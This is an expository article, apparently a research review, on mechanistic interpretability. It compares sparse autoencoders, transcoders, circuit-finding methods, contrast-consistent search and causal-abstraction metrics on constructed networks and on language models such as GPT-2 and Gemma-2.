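| Northeast | 0.71 × N + 0.71 × E | 1 × NE |
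| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |
| Active entries, summed over all eight headings | 12 | 12 |
| Total activity over all eight headings | 9.66 | 9.66 |

If λ is 0.1, both dictionaries have a total loss of 0.97, so training does not favor either. One researcher might report that the network has a feature for north and builds northeast by combining north and east. Another might run the same procedure from different starting weights and report a feature for northeast, with north as the combination. Both descriptions would fit the vectors perfectly, so the fit would not be evidence about which headings are basic to the network.

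An SAE with eight entries could give each heading its own entry, which would lower the total loss to 0.8. The number of headings that look basic therefore depends on the size of the dictionary.

### Transcoders and circuit tracing

While an SAE describes the network's state at one site, a transcoder is a sparse substitute for a step of the computation. Each layer of a transformer contains a feed-forward block, a small network that processes every token's vector separately, and its neurons are often as hard to interpret as those elsewhere. A transcoder takes the block's input and learns to predict the block's output through a large, mostly inactive dictionary. Its loss has the same form as an SAE's, except that the target is the block's output instead of the input. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) used this method to trace connections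 between features.

The connections are easier to calculate because the substitute is simple. A feature's direct influence on a later one is its activity multiplied by the overlap between its decoder direction and the later feature's encoder direction. For example, an activity of 2 and an overlap of 0.3 add 0.6 to the later feature's input.

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) extended the idea to whole language models. They analyze one prompt at a time, replacing the feed-forward blocks with transcoders and keeping the original model's attention patterns (which tokens each token draws information from). They then graph how features influence one another from the prompt to the output, with error terms for whatever the transcoders fail to reproduce. The graph describes this substitute model, so researchers still have to intervene on the original model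 to check whether it works the same way.

### From a feature to a claim

A trained SAE is a list of tens of thousands of unnamed directions, and a researcher has to choose which ones to study. A random sample is representative of the list but will probably miss any particular concept. To find a feature for positive sentiment, a researcher can run the SAE on positive and negative reviews and keep the features whose average activity differs most between the two. This step is supervised because it requires labelled examples.

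To name the features, Korznikov and colleagues gave a language model up to 15 passages that activated a feature most strongly and asked for a short description, such as "math expressions". They then gave a second language model the description and 100 new passages, half of which activated the feature, and asked it to predict which ones did. The feature's interpretability score is the share of passages the second model classified correctly, so guessing gives about 0.5.

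To test whether the feature affects the output, the researcher intervenes by changing its activity, decoding the result and running the rest of the network. In tests by Korznikov and colleagues, the model initially places Paris in France, and the researcher replaces selected features of "Paris" with their values for "Tokyo". The edit succeeds if the model then places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the city's language.

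Joshi and colleagues sort such evidence into three levels, based on the computer scientist Judea Pearl's "causal ladder". Observations can establish associations, and interventions can establish effects. Claims about what would have happened in a particular case need further assumptions about what stays fixed.

| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate reconstruction from few active entries | The dictionary describes the activations compactly | Whether another dictionary would do equally well |
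| A description that predicts where a feature is active | The feature is associated with the described text | Whether the network uses the feature |
| Outputs that change after an intervention on the feature | The feature influences these outputs on the tested prompts | Whether it is necessary, or the only route, or works on other prompts |

In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues compared 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers with the evidence behind them. About half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. Much of the mismatch came from verbs such as "encodes", which they counted as causal although some researchers use them more loosely. They see the result as a sign of unsettled vocabulary rather than unreliable findings.

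### The assumptions behind a dictionary

An SAE replaces a hypothesis about one task with general assumptions about how networks store information. One assumption is that only a few features are active at a time. This sparsity lets a network represent more concepts than its vectors have entries, because concepts that rarely occur together can share space with little interference. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, consider sparsity plausible for language, where a concept such as "serendipitous" is rare. They doubt that it holds for board games, since a useful chess concept such as a knight fork need not be rare.

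SAEs also assume that a concept is a direction. The compass headings break this assumption because they are values of a single angle, which a dictionary of directions splits into four or eight separate features. The small network that adds by rotating around circles is a real example, since it stores numbers as angles. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) describes two ways a dictionary can capture a curved shape like this. A group of directions can span the space that contains the shape, or the entries can act as points spread along it. In both cases the entries represent the concept only as a group, so a researcher who studies one entry at a time may miss it.

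The form of the encoder adds more specific assumptions. *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) shows that each type of SAE suits a particular arrangement of concepts, and tests what happens when the data have a different arrangement. Different SAEs recovered different concepts, so a concept missing from one SAE may appear in another type trained on the same network.

The researcher sets the size of the SAE's dictionary, which affects how finely it divides concepts. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) describes a feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as text, that split into three features in a larger SAE, for letters, digits and encoded text. Some features in larger SAEs also combined several features from a smaller one. The paper introduces "meta-SAEs", which decompose the directions of another SAE into simpler ones. There is little reason to treat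 a feature as a basic unit of the network if it can be divided again.

Training data matter because training rewards an SAE more for representing common concepts than rare ones. Korznikov and colleagues showed this using artificial vectors built from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time. They gave four types of SAE the correct dictionary size and number of active entries, which nobody knows for a real network. When every direction was equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. The other three types recovered almost none, although they still explained about 67% of the variation in the vectors. When some directions were much rarer than others, as in real text, all four types explained about 71% of the variation, but TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the others only 7 to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

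This result suggests that an SAE could reconstruct a model's activations well and still have no entry for a rare but important behaviour, such as one that occurs once in a million tokens. The percentages do not apply directly to real models, because the artificial directions were active independently of one another, unlike concepts in language. Korznikov and colleagues expect realistic correlations to make recovery harder.

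### Features that change between training runs

If an SAE discovers the network's own features, two SAEs trained on the same activations should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. They compared the features' directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. They counted a feature as shared if it had a consistent partner in the other SAE with a similarity of at least 0.7, which means an angle of at most about 45 degrees.

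Only 42% of features were shared in Pythia 160M, a small language model, and 30% in Llama 3 8B, where the dictionary was four times as large. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical SAE appeared in none of the others. Many of these were hard to interpret, but some had accurate descriptions. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up the activations, rather than a complete list of the features the model uses.

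Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, are more optimistic. They matched the features of two SAEs one to one and averaged the similarities:

consistency = (1/d) · Σ |cos(aᵢ, a′ᵢ)|

Here d is the number of dictionary entries, and aᵢ and a′ᵢ are the directions of a matched pair. TopK SAEs on Pythia 160M reached a consistency of about 0.80. Similarity averaged 0.96 for the most common features and 0.51 for the rarest.

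These figures contradict those of Paulo and Belrose less than they seem to, because average similarity can be high even when a sizeable minority of features have no good match. Song and colleagues also used a dictionary half as large and chose the training settings that gave the most consistent features. But the results do conflict on the type of SAE. Paulo and Belrose found TopK SAEs less consistent than SAEs with the penalty on total activity, while Song and colleagues found them more consistent.

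Song and colleagues support TopK with a theorem about when a dictionary is unique. Its main condition is that no two different combinations of at most k entries produce the same vector. The compass dictionary of N, E, S and W fails this condition for k = 2, because equal amounts of north and south cancel out and give the same vector as no entries. Every solution contains the same directions, apart from order and scale, if the main condition holds, reconstruction is perfect, and the data are varied enough.

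The theorem's data requirement is hard to satisfy. It guarantees uniqueness with a suitable set of

n = k · C(d, k)²

examples, where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k entries from d. For 16 entries with 3 active, this is about 940,000. For 16,384 entries with 64 active, which is a modest SAE, it exceeds 10³⁶⁰. Fewer examples can be enough, since Song and colleagues needed only 50,000 artificial vectors to recover the 16 directions with an average similarity of 0.97. But the theorem gives no practical assurance that an SAE on a language model has found a unique answer.

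*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev et al., 2026) explains part of the instability. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 with different starting weights. A feature reappeared in another SAE about 75% of the time on average, but most features reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. The unstable features mattered little individually. Removing them hardly affected the reconstruction or the model's predictions, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many of them as of the stable features. Descriptions of the unstable features also mentioned fragments of words more often (39%, against 11% for stable features).

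As a group, however, the unstable features spanned much the same subspace in every run. One would expect this if they resembled the compass headings, where both dictionaries describe the same plane with different arrows. Claims about the subspace could then be reproducible even though claims about individual features are not.

Agreement between runs is still weaker evidence than it looks, because all the runs use the same data, dictionary size and form of sparsity and can therefore make the same mistake. Disagreement does not prove that the features are wrong. When Song and colleagues gave an SAE twice as many entries as there were true directions, it matched those directions with an average similarity of 0.95, but two runs matched each other at only 0.77. The spare entries gave each run several acceptable ways to represent the same direction.

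### Random networks and random dictionaries

A network with untrained weights contains no learned algorithm, so it is a simple check on any method meant to find one. Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on the same models with random weights. They measured how well a language model's descriptions predicted which tokens activated each feature.

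In many settings, random networks scored close to trained ones, and the gap narrowed as the models grew. Scores fell to about chance only in a control where every occurrence of a token received a new random vector, which destroyed any consistent link between the text and the activations.

Heap and colleagues suggest that much of the structure was already in the text. If an input vector is a sparse sum x = Dz, and a layer multiplies it by random weights W, the result is

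Wx = (WD)z

The directions have changed from D to WD, but the sparse activities z are the same. An SAE could recover these activities, and its features could receive sensible descriptions, such as "the word 'bank'", without reflecting anything the network had learned. This derivation covers only a single multiplication, and Heap and colleagues leave open whether random networks mainly preserve such structure or also create it.

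On closer inspection, the features did differ between the two kinds of network. Those from random networks responded mostly to one or a few tokens at every depth, while those from later layers of trained networks responded to a wider range, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. The finding is therefore about the usual scores, and Heap and colleagues do not claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained networks than in random ones.

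Korznikov and colleagues randomised the SAE instead of the network. In one version they fixed the dictionary's directions at random values, and in another they fixed the encoder. In a milder "soft-frozen" version, each direction could move during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. On Gemma-2 2B, their partly random SAEs did almost as well as fully trained ones:

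| Test | Fully trained SAE | Partly random SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variation explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability score | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Predicting a concept from features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The soft-frozen dictionary was less random than it sounds, because a similarity of 0.8 lets a direction turn by up to 37 degrees. A random direction among 2,304 dimensions is nearly perpendicular to any particular concept, so training can turn it considerably closer to one within that limit. Completely fixed random directions did worse, explaining only 58% of the variation and scoring 0.57 to 0.62 on the editing test. Learning the directions therefore helped, but less than high scores would suggest.

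The random versions probably succeed partly because the dictionary is so large. Among tens of thousands of features, a few will match almost any concept by chance, and the researcher then selects them with labelled examples. The editing test also trains a mask to choose which features to exchange. A high score can therefore result from a good search through a large and partly arbitrary set. Korznikov and colleagues criticise the tests rather than SAEs themselves, and recommend random baselines as a minimum requirement for new types of SAE.

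### Contrast-consistent search

An earlier dispute concerned contrast-consistent search, a method that looks for one concept without labels. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* to find out whether a language model represents a statement as true, even if the model outputs something else. The method relies on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true.

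The method turns each question into two statements, x⁺ with the answer "yes" and x⁻ with the answer "no". It then trains a probe on the model's activations, which gives each statement a probability p. The loss for a question is

L = (p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻)))² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

The first term requires the two probabilities to add up to 1. The second penalizes the probe for assigning 0.5 to everything. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. Across six models and ten sets of questions, the resulting probes were on average 4 percentage points more accurate than asking the models directly.

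Farquhar, Varma and colleagues replied in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (2023) that many features other than truth satisfy the same loss. A probe can reach zero loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of the question, such as whether it mentions an animal. It assigns 1 to x⁺ and 0 to x⁻ if the question has the property, and the reverse if it does not, so the two probabilities always add up to 1 and are never uncertain.

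Their experiments showed that this can happen in practice. When they added one of two irrelevant words at random to each text, the method could learn which word they had added. When the prompt included a character's opinion, it could learn the opinion instead of the correct answer. These results show that the loss does not distinguish truth from other features, so the method's success depends on which feature stands out. They do not show that the probes of Burns and colleagues missed the truth, because these prompts made the distracting feature unusually prominent. Although the method used no labels, it still had truth as its target, and negation was too weak a description to single truth out.

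### How expectations enter through repeated adjustment

Potts argues that most work with SAEs involves a weaker kind of supervision. Researchers usually have some idea of which features should appear. If those features are missing, they change the sparsity, the dictionary or the training data and try again until the features look right. The series of runs therefore moves towards a target, even though no single run contains one. Potts also mentions work from 2024 in which SAEs trained on text from a specific task did better on that task than general-purpose SAEs, which shows how much the choice of data can affect the outcome.

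When an expected concept never appears, either the network lacks it or the SAE failed to find it, and the only way to learn more with SAEs is to train another one. Training a large collection of SAEs takes a lot of compute, but Korznikov and colleagues needed only 12 hours for each of theirs, which suggests that repeated attempts are often practical. Short training times also make this informal tuning easier.

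Chris Olah and Adam Jermyn of Anthropic have defended exploratory work, arguing that researchers in a young field still need to work out its goals and that fixed measures of success could close off new ideas too early. Potts has some sympathy with this view, but he thinks a field without benchmarks tends to follow fashion and give well-known groups an advantage.

Researchers can also tune an SAE without relying on what they hope to see. Song and colleagues chose their settings by how well separate runs agreed, which requires no opinion about what the features mean. A researcher who tunes an SAE can only change general conditions such as its size and data, whereas DAS receives the desired output for every training example. Repeated tuning can still favour a dictionary that contains an expected concept, but it gives the researcher far less control than DAS over that concept's role in the network.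 The risk of bias is greatest when a paper reports only the final SAE and doesn't mention the earlier ones.

### Observed states and interventions

In *State of Interpretability & Ideas for Scaling Up*, Geiger objects that SAEs are trained only on the states a network reaches on ordinary inputs, never on what happens after someone changes one of those states. He compares this to "doing science without ever doing experiments" and sees no reason to expect it to produce a full causal account of a network.

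A member of Geiger's audience disagreed, arguing that researchers usually distrust observational data because it can have hidden common causes, but they can observe every value inside a network. Observation should therefore be as good as intervention. Geiger answered that interventions supply data that the SAE's training set lacks, and that they are easy to generate.

Suppose a network has one direction for French and a perpendicular one for accented letters, which always occur together at equal strength in the training text. Later layers use only the direction for French. A dictionary with two separate entries needs an activity of 1 for each, a total of 2, while a single entry halfway between them needs only 1.41, so the sparsity penalty favours the combined entry. Although every value in the network is visible, ordinary text can't show which of the two directions later layers use, because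 both are always present together.

Researchers can still intervene on an SAE's entries after training. Potts similarly argues that almost any interpretability method can be used causally, and that the important question is what conclusion a particular use supports. In the example, changing the combined entry would alter the output, which would be evidence that the entry has an effect. But it would also wrongly suggest that accented letters play a part. To discover that they don't, the researcher would have to change the two directions separately, and the SAE doesn't show that there are two.

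Geiger proposes including the results of interventions in the training data. He accepts that SAEs might find a feature nobody had thought of, but sees little use for them once a researcher can state what a feature should do, because the researcher can then use that description to create training data for a supervised method.

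## Which methods recover an algorithm that was built into the network?

Supervised and unsupervised methods are both hard to check on an ordinary trained network because nobody knows which algorithm it uses. Some researchers therefore build networks that follow a known algorithm, run interpretability methods on them, and compare the findings with that algorithm.

### How to build an algorithm into a network

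*Tracr* (2023) introduced a compiler that turns short programs into transformer weights without training. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to steps a transformer can carry out. One program ranks each number in a list by counting how many others are smaller, so the list 4, 1, 5 gets the ranks 1, 0, 2. The compiler turns comparisons between positions into attention heads and calculations at a single position into feed-forward blocks. According to *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026), the program's variables must lie at right angles to one another in the activation vectors. A researcher therefore knows exactly where the network stores each variable.

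Compiled networks differ from trained ones in that most of their weights and activations are zero (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024, *InterpBench*). They also have no superposition, in which a network fits more features into a vector than it has entries by letting them overlap. Such weights are easy to read. In *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) trained a second network to write out a compiled transformer's program from its weights. It reproduced more than 30% of the test programs exactly, and more than 70% of its programs computed the same function as the original. The 30% figure is the safer measure of whether it recovered the algorithm, since two programs can compute the same function by different steps.

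Gupta and colleagues used interchange intervention training to make networks follow a known circuit. In this method, the researcher decides in advance which component stands for which variable, and training adjusts the weights until swapping that component has the effect that the causal model predicts. DAS instead keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the directions that it swaps.

This training can leave the network with working parts that the causal model omits, because it never intervenes on the other components. Suppose the causal model multiplies an input x by 3 and then adds 2, and the researcher assigns the value 3x to one component. The trained network might have two further components that hold x and −x and add both to the output. They cancel on every ordinary input and when the researcher swaps the assigned component, so the network passes. But if the base is x = 1 and the source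 is x = 4, swapping only the component that holds x changes the output from 5 to 8.

Gupta and colleagues closed the loophole with a stricter version that also swaps the unassigned components during training and penalizes any change to the correct output. They used it to make 86 small transformers, 85 of them with circuits taken from compiled RASP programs. The last one completes sentences like the one about Mary, John and the apple. It finds the repeated name, passes it to the end of the sentence, and raises the score of every other name.

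When Gupta and colleagues left out the strict penalty, components outside the intended circuit often affected the output. With the penalty, swapping those components or replacing their activations with averages had little effect, but setting the activations to zero did change the output. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the circuits may therefore not be entirely true, but note that researchers widely consider zeroing unreliable. The ground truth is thus more certain for a compiled network, where the program fixes every weight, than for one trained to imitate a circuit on a particular set of inputs.

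### Counting false positives and misses

Researchers usually test a circuit found in an ordinary language model by checking whether it behaves like the whole model. In a constructed network, they can also compare each connection with the true circuit. If the true circuit has 20 connections and a method reports 25, of which 15 are correct, the method has produced ten false positives and five misses. A test of behaviour can overlook both kinds of error, because unnecessary connections may do no harm and a missing one may have a substitute.

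Most circuit-finding methods give every connection a score, and the researcher chooses a cut-off. Researchers can compare methods without fixing the cut-off by using the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen connection inside the circuit scores higher than a randomly chosen one outside it. A perfect ranking has an AUROC of 1, and a random one averages 0.5.

Gupta and colleagues compared five methods on 16 of their networks. ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, clearly beat subnetwork probing, which learns a mask over the network's components. A randomly chosen ACDC result was better about 74% of the time. Earlier comparisons of the two methods, mainly on circuits that people had worked out by hand, found no significant difference. Those circuits may contain errors, so a method that disagrees with one may be right.

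### One constructed network and GPT-2

For the MIB benchmark, Mueller and colleagues measured each method's AUROC on their one constructed network, which follows a simplified version of the sentence-completion circuit. For ordinary language models, where they had no true circuit to compare against, they measured how well circuits reproduced the model's behaviour.

Several of their methods are versions of edge attribution patching. It estimates how much the output would change if a researcher replaced the activation that one component sends to another:

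estimated effect = (a − a′) · slope

Here a is the normal activation, a′ is the replacement, and the slope measures how strongly the output responds to a small change at the receiving component. If the replacement lowers the activation by 2 and the slope is 0.3, the estimate is 0.6. A few runs of the network are enough to estimate the effect of every connection, whereas exact patching tests them one at a time. The estimate is poor when the slope changes between a and a′, so a variant called integrated gradients averages the slope over several points between them.

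The researcher also has to choose the replacement activation a′. Mean ablation sets a′ to the component's average activation over many inputs. Counterfactual ablation sets it to the component's activation on a paired source input, as in an interchange intervention.

To score a circuit C in an ordinary model N, Mueller and colleagues replace everything outside it with activations from the source input and compute its faithfulness:

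f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

The quantity m is the model's preference for the base's correct answer over the source's, and ∅ is the model with every component replaced. If m is 3 for the full model, −3 with everything replaced and 2.4 for the circuit, then f = 5.4/6 = 0.9. Mueller and colleagues build circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the connections, and calculate the circuit-model distance:

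CMD = ∫ |1 − f(Cₖ)| dk

Here Cₖ is the circuit that contains a share k of the connections. A CMD of 0 means that the circuits match the model at every size. A second measure, the circuit performance ratio (CPR), is the area under f, so it is higher for circuits that favor the right answer more strongly than the model does. On GPT-2 Small, exact patching reached a CPR of 2.30, where 1 would correspond to favoring the right answer as strongly as the full model does. CMD is therefore the better measure for explaining what the model does.

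The methods rank quite differently on the two kinds of network:

| Method | Replacement during the search | Constructed network: AUROC (higher is better) | GPT-2 Small: CMD (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | None | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Exact edge patching | Counterfactual | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Edge attribution patching | Mean | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| Edge attribution patching | Counterfactual | 0.73 | 0.03 |
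| With integrated gradients (inputs) | Counterfactual | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| With integrated gradients (activations) | Counterfactual | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| Information flow routes | None | 0.71 | 0.42 |

Edge attribution patching did slightly better with mean ablation on the constructed network, but far better with counterfactual ablation on GPT-2. It also did better with counterfactual ablation on the other ten combinations of model and task in the public test.

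One likely reason is that the CMD uses the same kind of replacement as the counterfactual search. Suppose the base is a sentence in which Nick and John visit a car dealership and Nick offers someone a nail, and the source is the same sentence with the names Max and Fred. A component that carries information about the car dealership has much the same activation on both. The counterfactual search therefore gives it a score near zero, and leaving it out of the circuit barely changes the CMD, even if the model needs it. A search with mean ablation may give it a high score, because the average covers sentences set in other places. The resulting circuit then uses some of its limited connections for information that cannot improve its CMD.

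Mueller and colleagues expected counterfactual ablation to perform best, partly because its search resembles the evaluation and partly because its input pairs isolate the relevant distinction more precisely. The resemblance would inflate its score, whereas greater precision would be a real advantage. The constructed network helps to separate these explanations because its true connections stay the same whichever replacement a method uses. If greater precision were the main reason, counterfactual ablation should have performed best there too, but it did not. Information flow routes, a method that compares the outputs and inputs of components without intervening on them, provides similar evidence. It did poorly on GPT-2 but about as well as integrated gradients (inputs) on the constructed network.

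This evidence is weak, though, because the difference between 0.78 and 0.73 comes from a single network, and even the random ranking, averaged over three attempts, differed from its expected value of 0.5 by 0.06. These results give good reason to doubt the size of the advantage on GPT-2, but not to prefer mean ablation. The CMD on GPT-2 can still be a fair answer to the narrower question of which connections carry the difference between the two prompts.

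Exact edge patching gave a stranger result. It measures the effects that attribution patching only estimates, and it had the best CMD on GPT-2, yet it scored 0.28 on the constructed network, well below the 0.5 expected by chance. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few examples, because the method is slow, and that testing each connection separately may not predict what happens when several change together. Neither explanation fully accounts for a score this low. Too few examples should make a ranking noisier and move its score towards 0.5, but reversing this ranking would have given 0.72.

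The list of true connections could be part of the problem. In the sentence-completion network of Gupta and colleagues, whose design Mueller and colleagues followed closely, each step of the circuit is assigned to an entire layer. The strict penalty silences components outside the circuit, but nothing forces every attention head in an assigned layer to contribute. If some heads don't contribute, a method that correctly gives them low scores will appear to miss part of the circuit.

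### Which scores recognise a wrong explanation?

The circuit-finding methods above start from a task. A researcher who starts from a hypothesised algorithm instead needs a score that distinguishes correct explanations from wrong ones. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) compares more than thirty such scores on ten systems with known explanations. The systems include a simulated gas that should follow the gas laws, a circuit that adds two-bit numbers, the MOS 6502 processor found in early home computers, and a transformer compiled with Tracr. The researchers wrote the correct causal model and alignment map for each system by hand, then made wrong versions. For the compiled transformer, which ranks numbers, the wrong causal model ranks them in reverse.

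A good score should be near zero for the correct explanation and clearly higher for the wrong one. Scores based on causal interventions were the most reliable. Scores that compare only outputs, or that test whether a probe can read a variable from the system's state, were often low for wrong explanations too.

Méloux and colleagues then designed six harder cases in which the wrong explanation matches the system's ordinary behaviour. They compared interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) with their own score, the causal abstraction error (CAE). It is the average difference between the causal model's result after an intervention and the translated result of the matching intervention on the system:

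CAE = average of D(A(ν), τ(N(μ)))

Here ν is an intervention on the causal model A, μ is a matching intervention on the system N, τ is the alignment map, and D measures the difference between the two results. The full version also randomly changes parts of the system that the explanation treats as irrelevant.

| Error in the explanation | IIA | CAE without changes to "irrelevant" parts | Full CAE |
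|---|---|---|---|
| Omits a variable that scales the output | Missed | Missed | Detected |
| Omits a backup route to the output | Missed | Missed | Detected |
| Gives an intermediate variable the wrong value | Missed | Detected | Detected |
| Claims that a variable affects the output when it does not | Detected | Detected | Detected |
| Gives the wrong rule for a state that never normally occurs | Detected | Detected | Detected |
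| Claims that a variable does not affect the output when it does | Missed | Detected | Detected |

The backup route shows why the changes to supposedly irrelevant parts are needed. According to the explanation, x determines m and m determines the output y. In the system, y is also 1 whenever two other variables, a and b, differ. Both are normally 0, so the route stays inactive and swapping m does not reveal it. Setting a to 1 while leaving b at 0 turns the output on even when m is 0. Gupta and colleagues' strict penalty guards against the same error during training.

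Giving the intermediate variable the wrong value is a more debatable error. The system computes m = 2x and then y = m + 3, while the explanation has m = 3x and y = (2/3)m + 3. With x = 4 as the source, an interchange intervention sets m to 8 in the system and 12 in the causal model, and both output 11. The full CAE sets m to the same number in both. If that number is 12, the system outputs 15 and the causal model still outputs 11. Whether missing this difference counts against IIA depends on what the researcher claims. A researcher who claims only that the system stores some multiple of x is correct, because the two versions differ only in the units of m.

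Two of the other results do not follow from the usual definition of IIA. In the last case, the system computes m = 2x + 1 and y = 1.5m + 0.5, but in the explanation y = 3x + 2 regardless of m. With x = 1 as the base and x = 4 as the source, swapping m changes the system's output to 14 but leaves the causal model's at 5, so IIA should detect the error. IIA should miss the state that never normally occurs, because no source input can produce it. Méloux and colleagues may have used a variant of IIA with different interventions, so the count of two detections out of six may not hold for every version.

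The number of interventions also matters, since about 30 were enough to detect most of the errors but rare errors needed more. Méloux and colleagues compiled ranking programs for lists of 2 to 15 numbers and tested an explanation that was wrong only when the first number was the smallest. In a list of ten different numbers, this happens a tenth of the time, so 29 random trials give a 95% chance of seeing the error. The number of interventions they needed grew in proportion to the length of the list, as this reasoning predicts. By the same calculation, an error that affects one prompt in a million would take about three million random trials to detect.

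These tests support causal scoring more strongly than they support the CAE itself. At most two of the ten main systems have any parts that the explanation treats as irrelevant, so the case for checking such parts rests mostly on examples that the CAE's inventors designed. The compiled transformer is the only neural network among the ten, and its causal model contains only the input numbers and output ranks, with no internal variable to find. Méloux and colleagues also supplied a correct alignment map in every case, and they acknowledge that a sufficiently complicated map could still let a bad explanation pass.

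### Known directions for sparse autoencoders

Gupta and colleagues did not test SAEs because each of their networks performs a single small task and has too few features for superposition. Researchers have instead tested SAEs on artificial vectors built from known directions. When some directions were much rarer than others, most of the SAE types that Korznikov and colleagues tested recovered less than a tenth of all the directions but still reconstructed the vectors about as well as the best type.

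That result also implies many false positives. Each SAE had 3,200 entries, as many as there were true directions. If each recovered direction took up one entry, an SAE that recovered 9% of them had about 290 correct entries and about 2,900 that matched no true direction. A researcher with only the reconstruction score could not tell which entries were correct. As with circuits, an SAE could score well on reproducing the data even when most of its entries were wrong.

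Such tests favor SAEs in one respect, because the vectors are sums of a few directions, as the method assumes. But nothing computes an output from the vectors, so the tests can show whether an SAE recovers the directions that generated the data, but not whether it would find the directions that a network uses.

### Are constructed networks too clean?

A method's success on a constructed network may be weak evidence that it will work on a trained one. *Tracr* acknowledges that compiled networks have limited realism and that nobody is likely to compile a full language model. Thurnherr and Riesen's decompiler relied on the simple form of compiled weights, so its success gives little reason to expect it to work on a model such as GPT-2.

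Gupta and colleagues answer that the networks they construct by training are more realistic than compiled ones. The constructed networks' weights are distributed much like those of an ordinary network trained on the same task. When the researchers ran ACDC on all three kinds of network and removed the components it left out of the circuit, the constructed networks' accuracy followed the ordinary networks' accuracy more closely than the compiled networks' did. This evidence is useful, but it comes from small networks that each perform one task, so it does not show that the constructed networks resemble a language model, in which thousands of tasks share the same components and a method can wrongly assign part of one circuit to another.

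Their other reply is that a method that cannot find the circuit in such a simple network will not find one in a large language model. In a similar test in 2017, Jonas and Kording applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a microprocessor they could observe completely, and failed to work out how it was organised. Méloux and colleagues describe this test as sobering.

That reply holds only if constructed networks are easier in every respect, and they may not be. Gupta and colleagues found very small gradients in their networks, possibly because training continued until every swap on the validation data gave the right output. Subnetwork probing and plain edge attribution patching both rely on gradients, so the way the networks were made could partly explain why both did worse than ACDC. A failure on a constructed network is strong evidence against a method only if the same obstacle exists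 in ordinary networks.

Gupta and colleagues propose building several circuits into each network and assigning variables to subspaces instead of whole attention heads. Researchers could then run DAS and SAEs on the same known variables and count each method's false positives and misses.

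## Which methods best locate known concepts in trained language models?

Researchers can compare methods on an ordinary language model by naming a concept in advance, such as the continent a city is on, and testing how well each method finds it. Unlike in a constructed network, they cannot count a method's false positives and misses. The ranking depends on how they want to use the concept, because a method can be good at recognising it in new text but poor at making the model write about it.

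### Multiple-choice answers and facts about cities

In the causal-variable part of the MIB benchmark, Mueller and colleagues test methods on two-digit addition, the sentences about Mary and John, two sets of multiple-choice questions, and facts about cities. One multiple-choice set is artificial and states the answer in the question, for example by saying that a box is brown and then asking for its colour. The other, ARC (Easy), has science questions for schoolchildren. Most of the tests use Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B.

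In the causal model for multiple-choice questions, the position of the right option determines the output letter. A lookup table supplies the position for every question, so the hypothesis covers only the last step, in which the network turns a position into a letter, and not how the network works out which option is right. The input pairs vary the order of the options, their letters, or both, to separate position from letter.

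The facts about cities come from RAVEL, an earlier benchmark for separating attributes of the same thing. Its causal model gives each city a country, a continent and a language, and outputs the attribute queried in the prompt. A successful swap changes one attribute and leaves the others unchanged. For example, Korznikov and colleagues tried to change Paris's country to Japan while keeping its language French.

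Mueller and colleagues balance the prompts so that half ask for the attribute they are swapping and half ask for another. A method that copies everything about the source city gets only the first half right, and one that copies nothing gets only the second half right. Both score about 50%, so a useful method has to score higher.

The table gives the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) for Gemma-2, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets:

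| Method | Answer position, ARC (Easy) | Answer letter, ARC (Easy) | Continent, RAVEL | Country, RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 76 (88) | 88 (94) | 75 (85) | 57 (67) |
| Neurons with a mask | 63 (80) | 82 (99) | 66 (71) | 53 (65) |
| PCA with a mask | 64 (81) | 78 (98) | 63 (70) | 47 (53) |
| SAE with a mask | 54 (70) | 70 (89) | 64 (72) | 49 (56) |
| Whole-state patching | 43 (74) | 63 (100) | 48 (62) | 49 (57) |

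DAS had the best average in every test outside addition. It separated the continent from the other attributes fairly well, but its 57% average on country was only a little better than copying everything or nothing.

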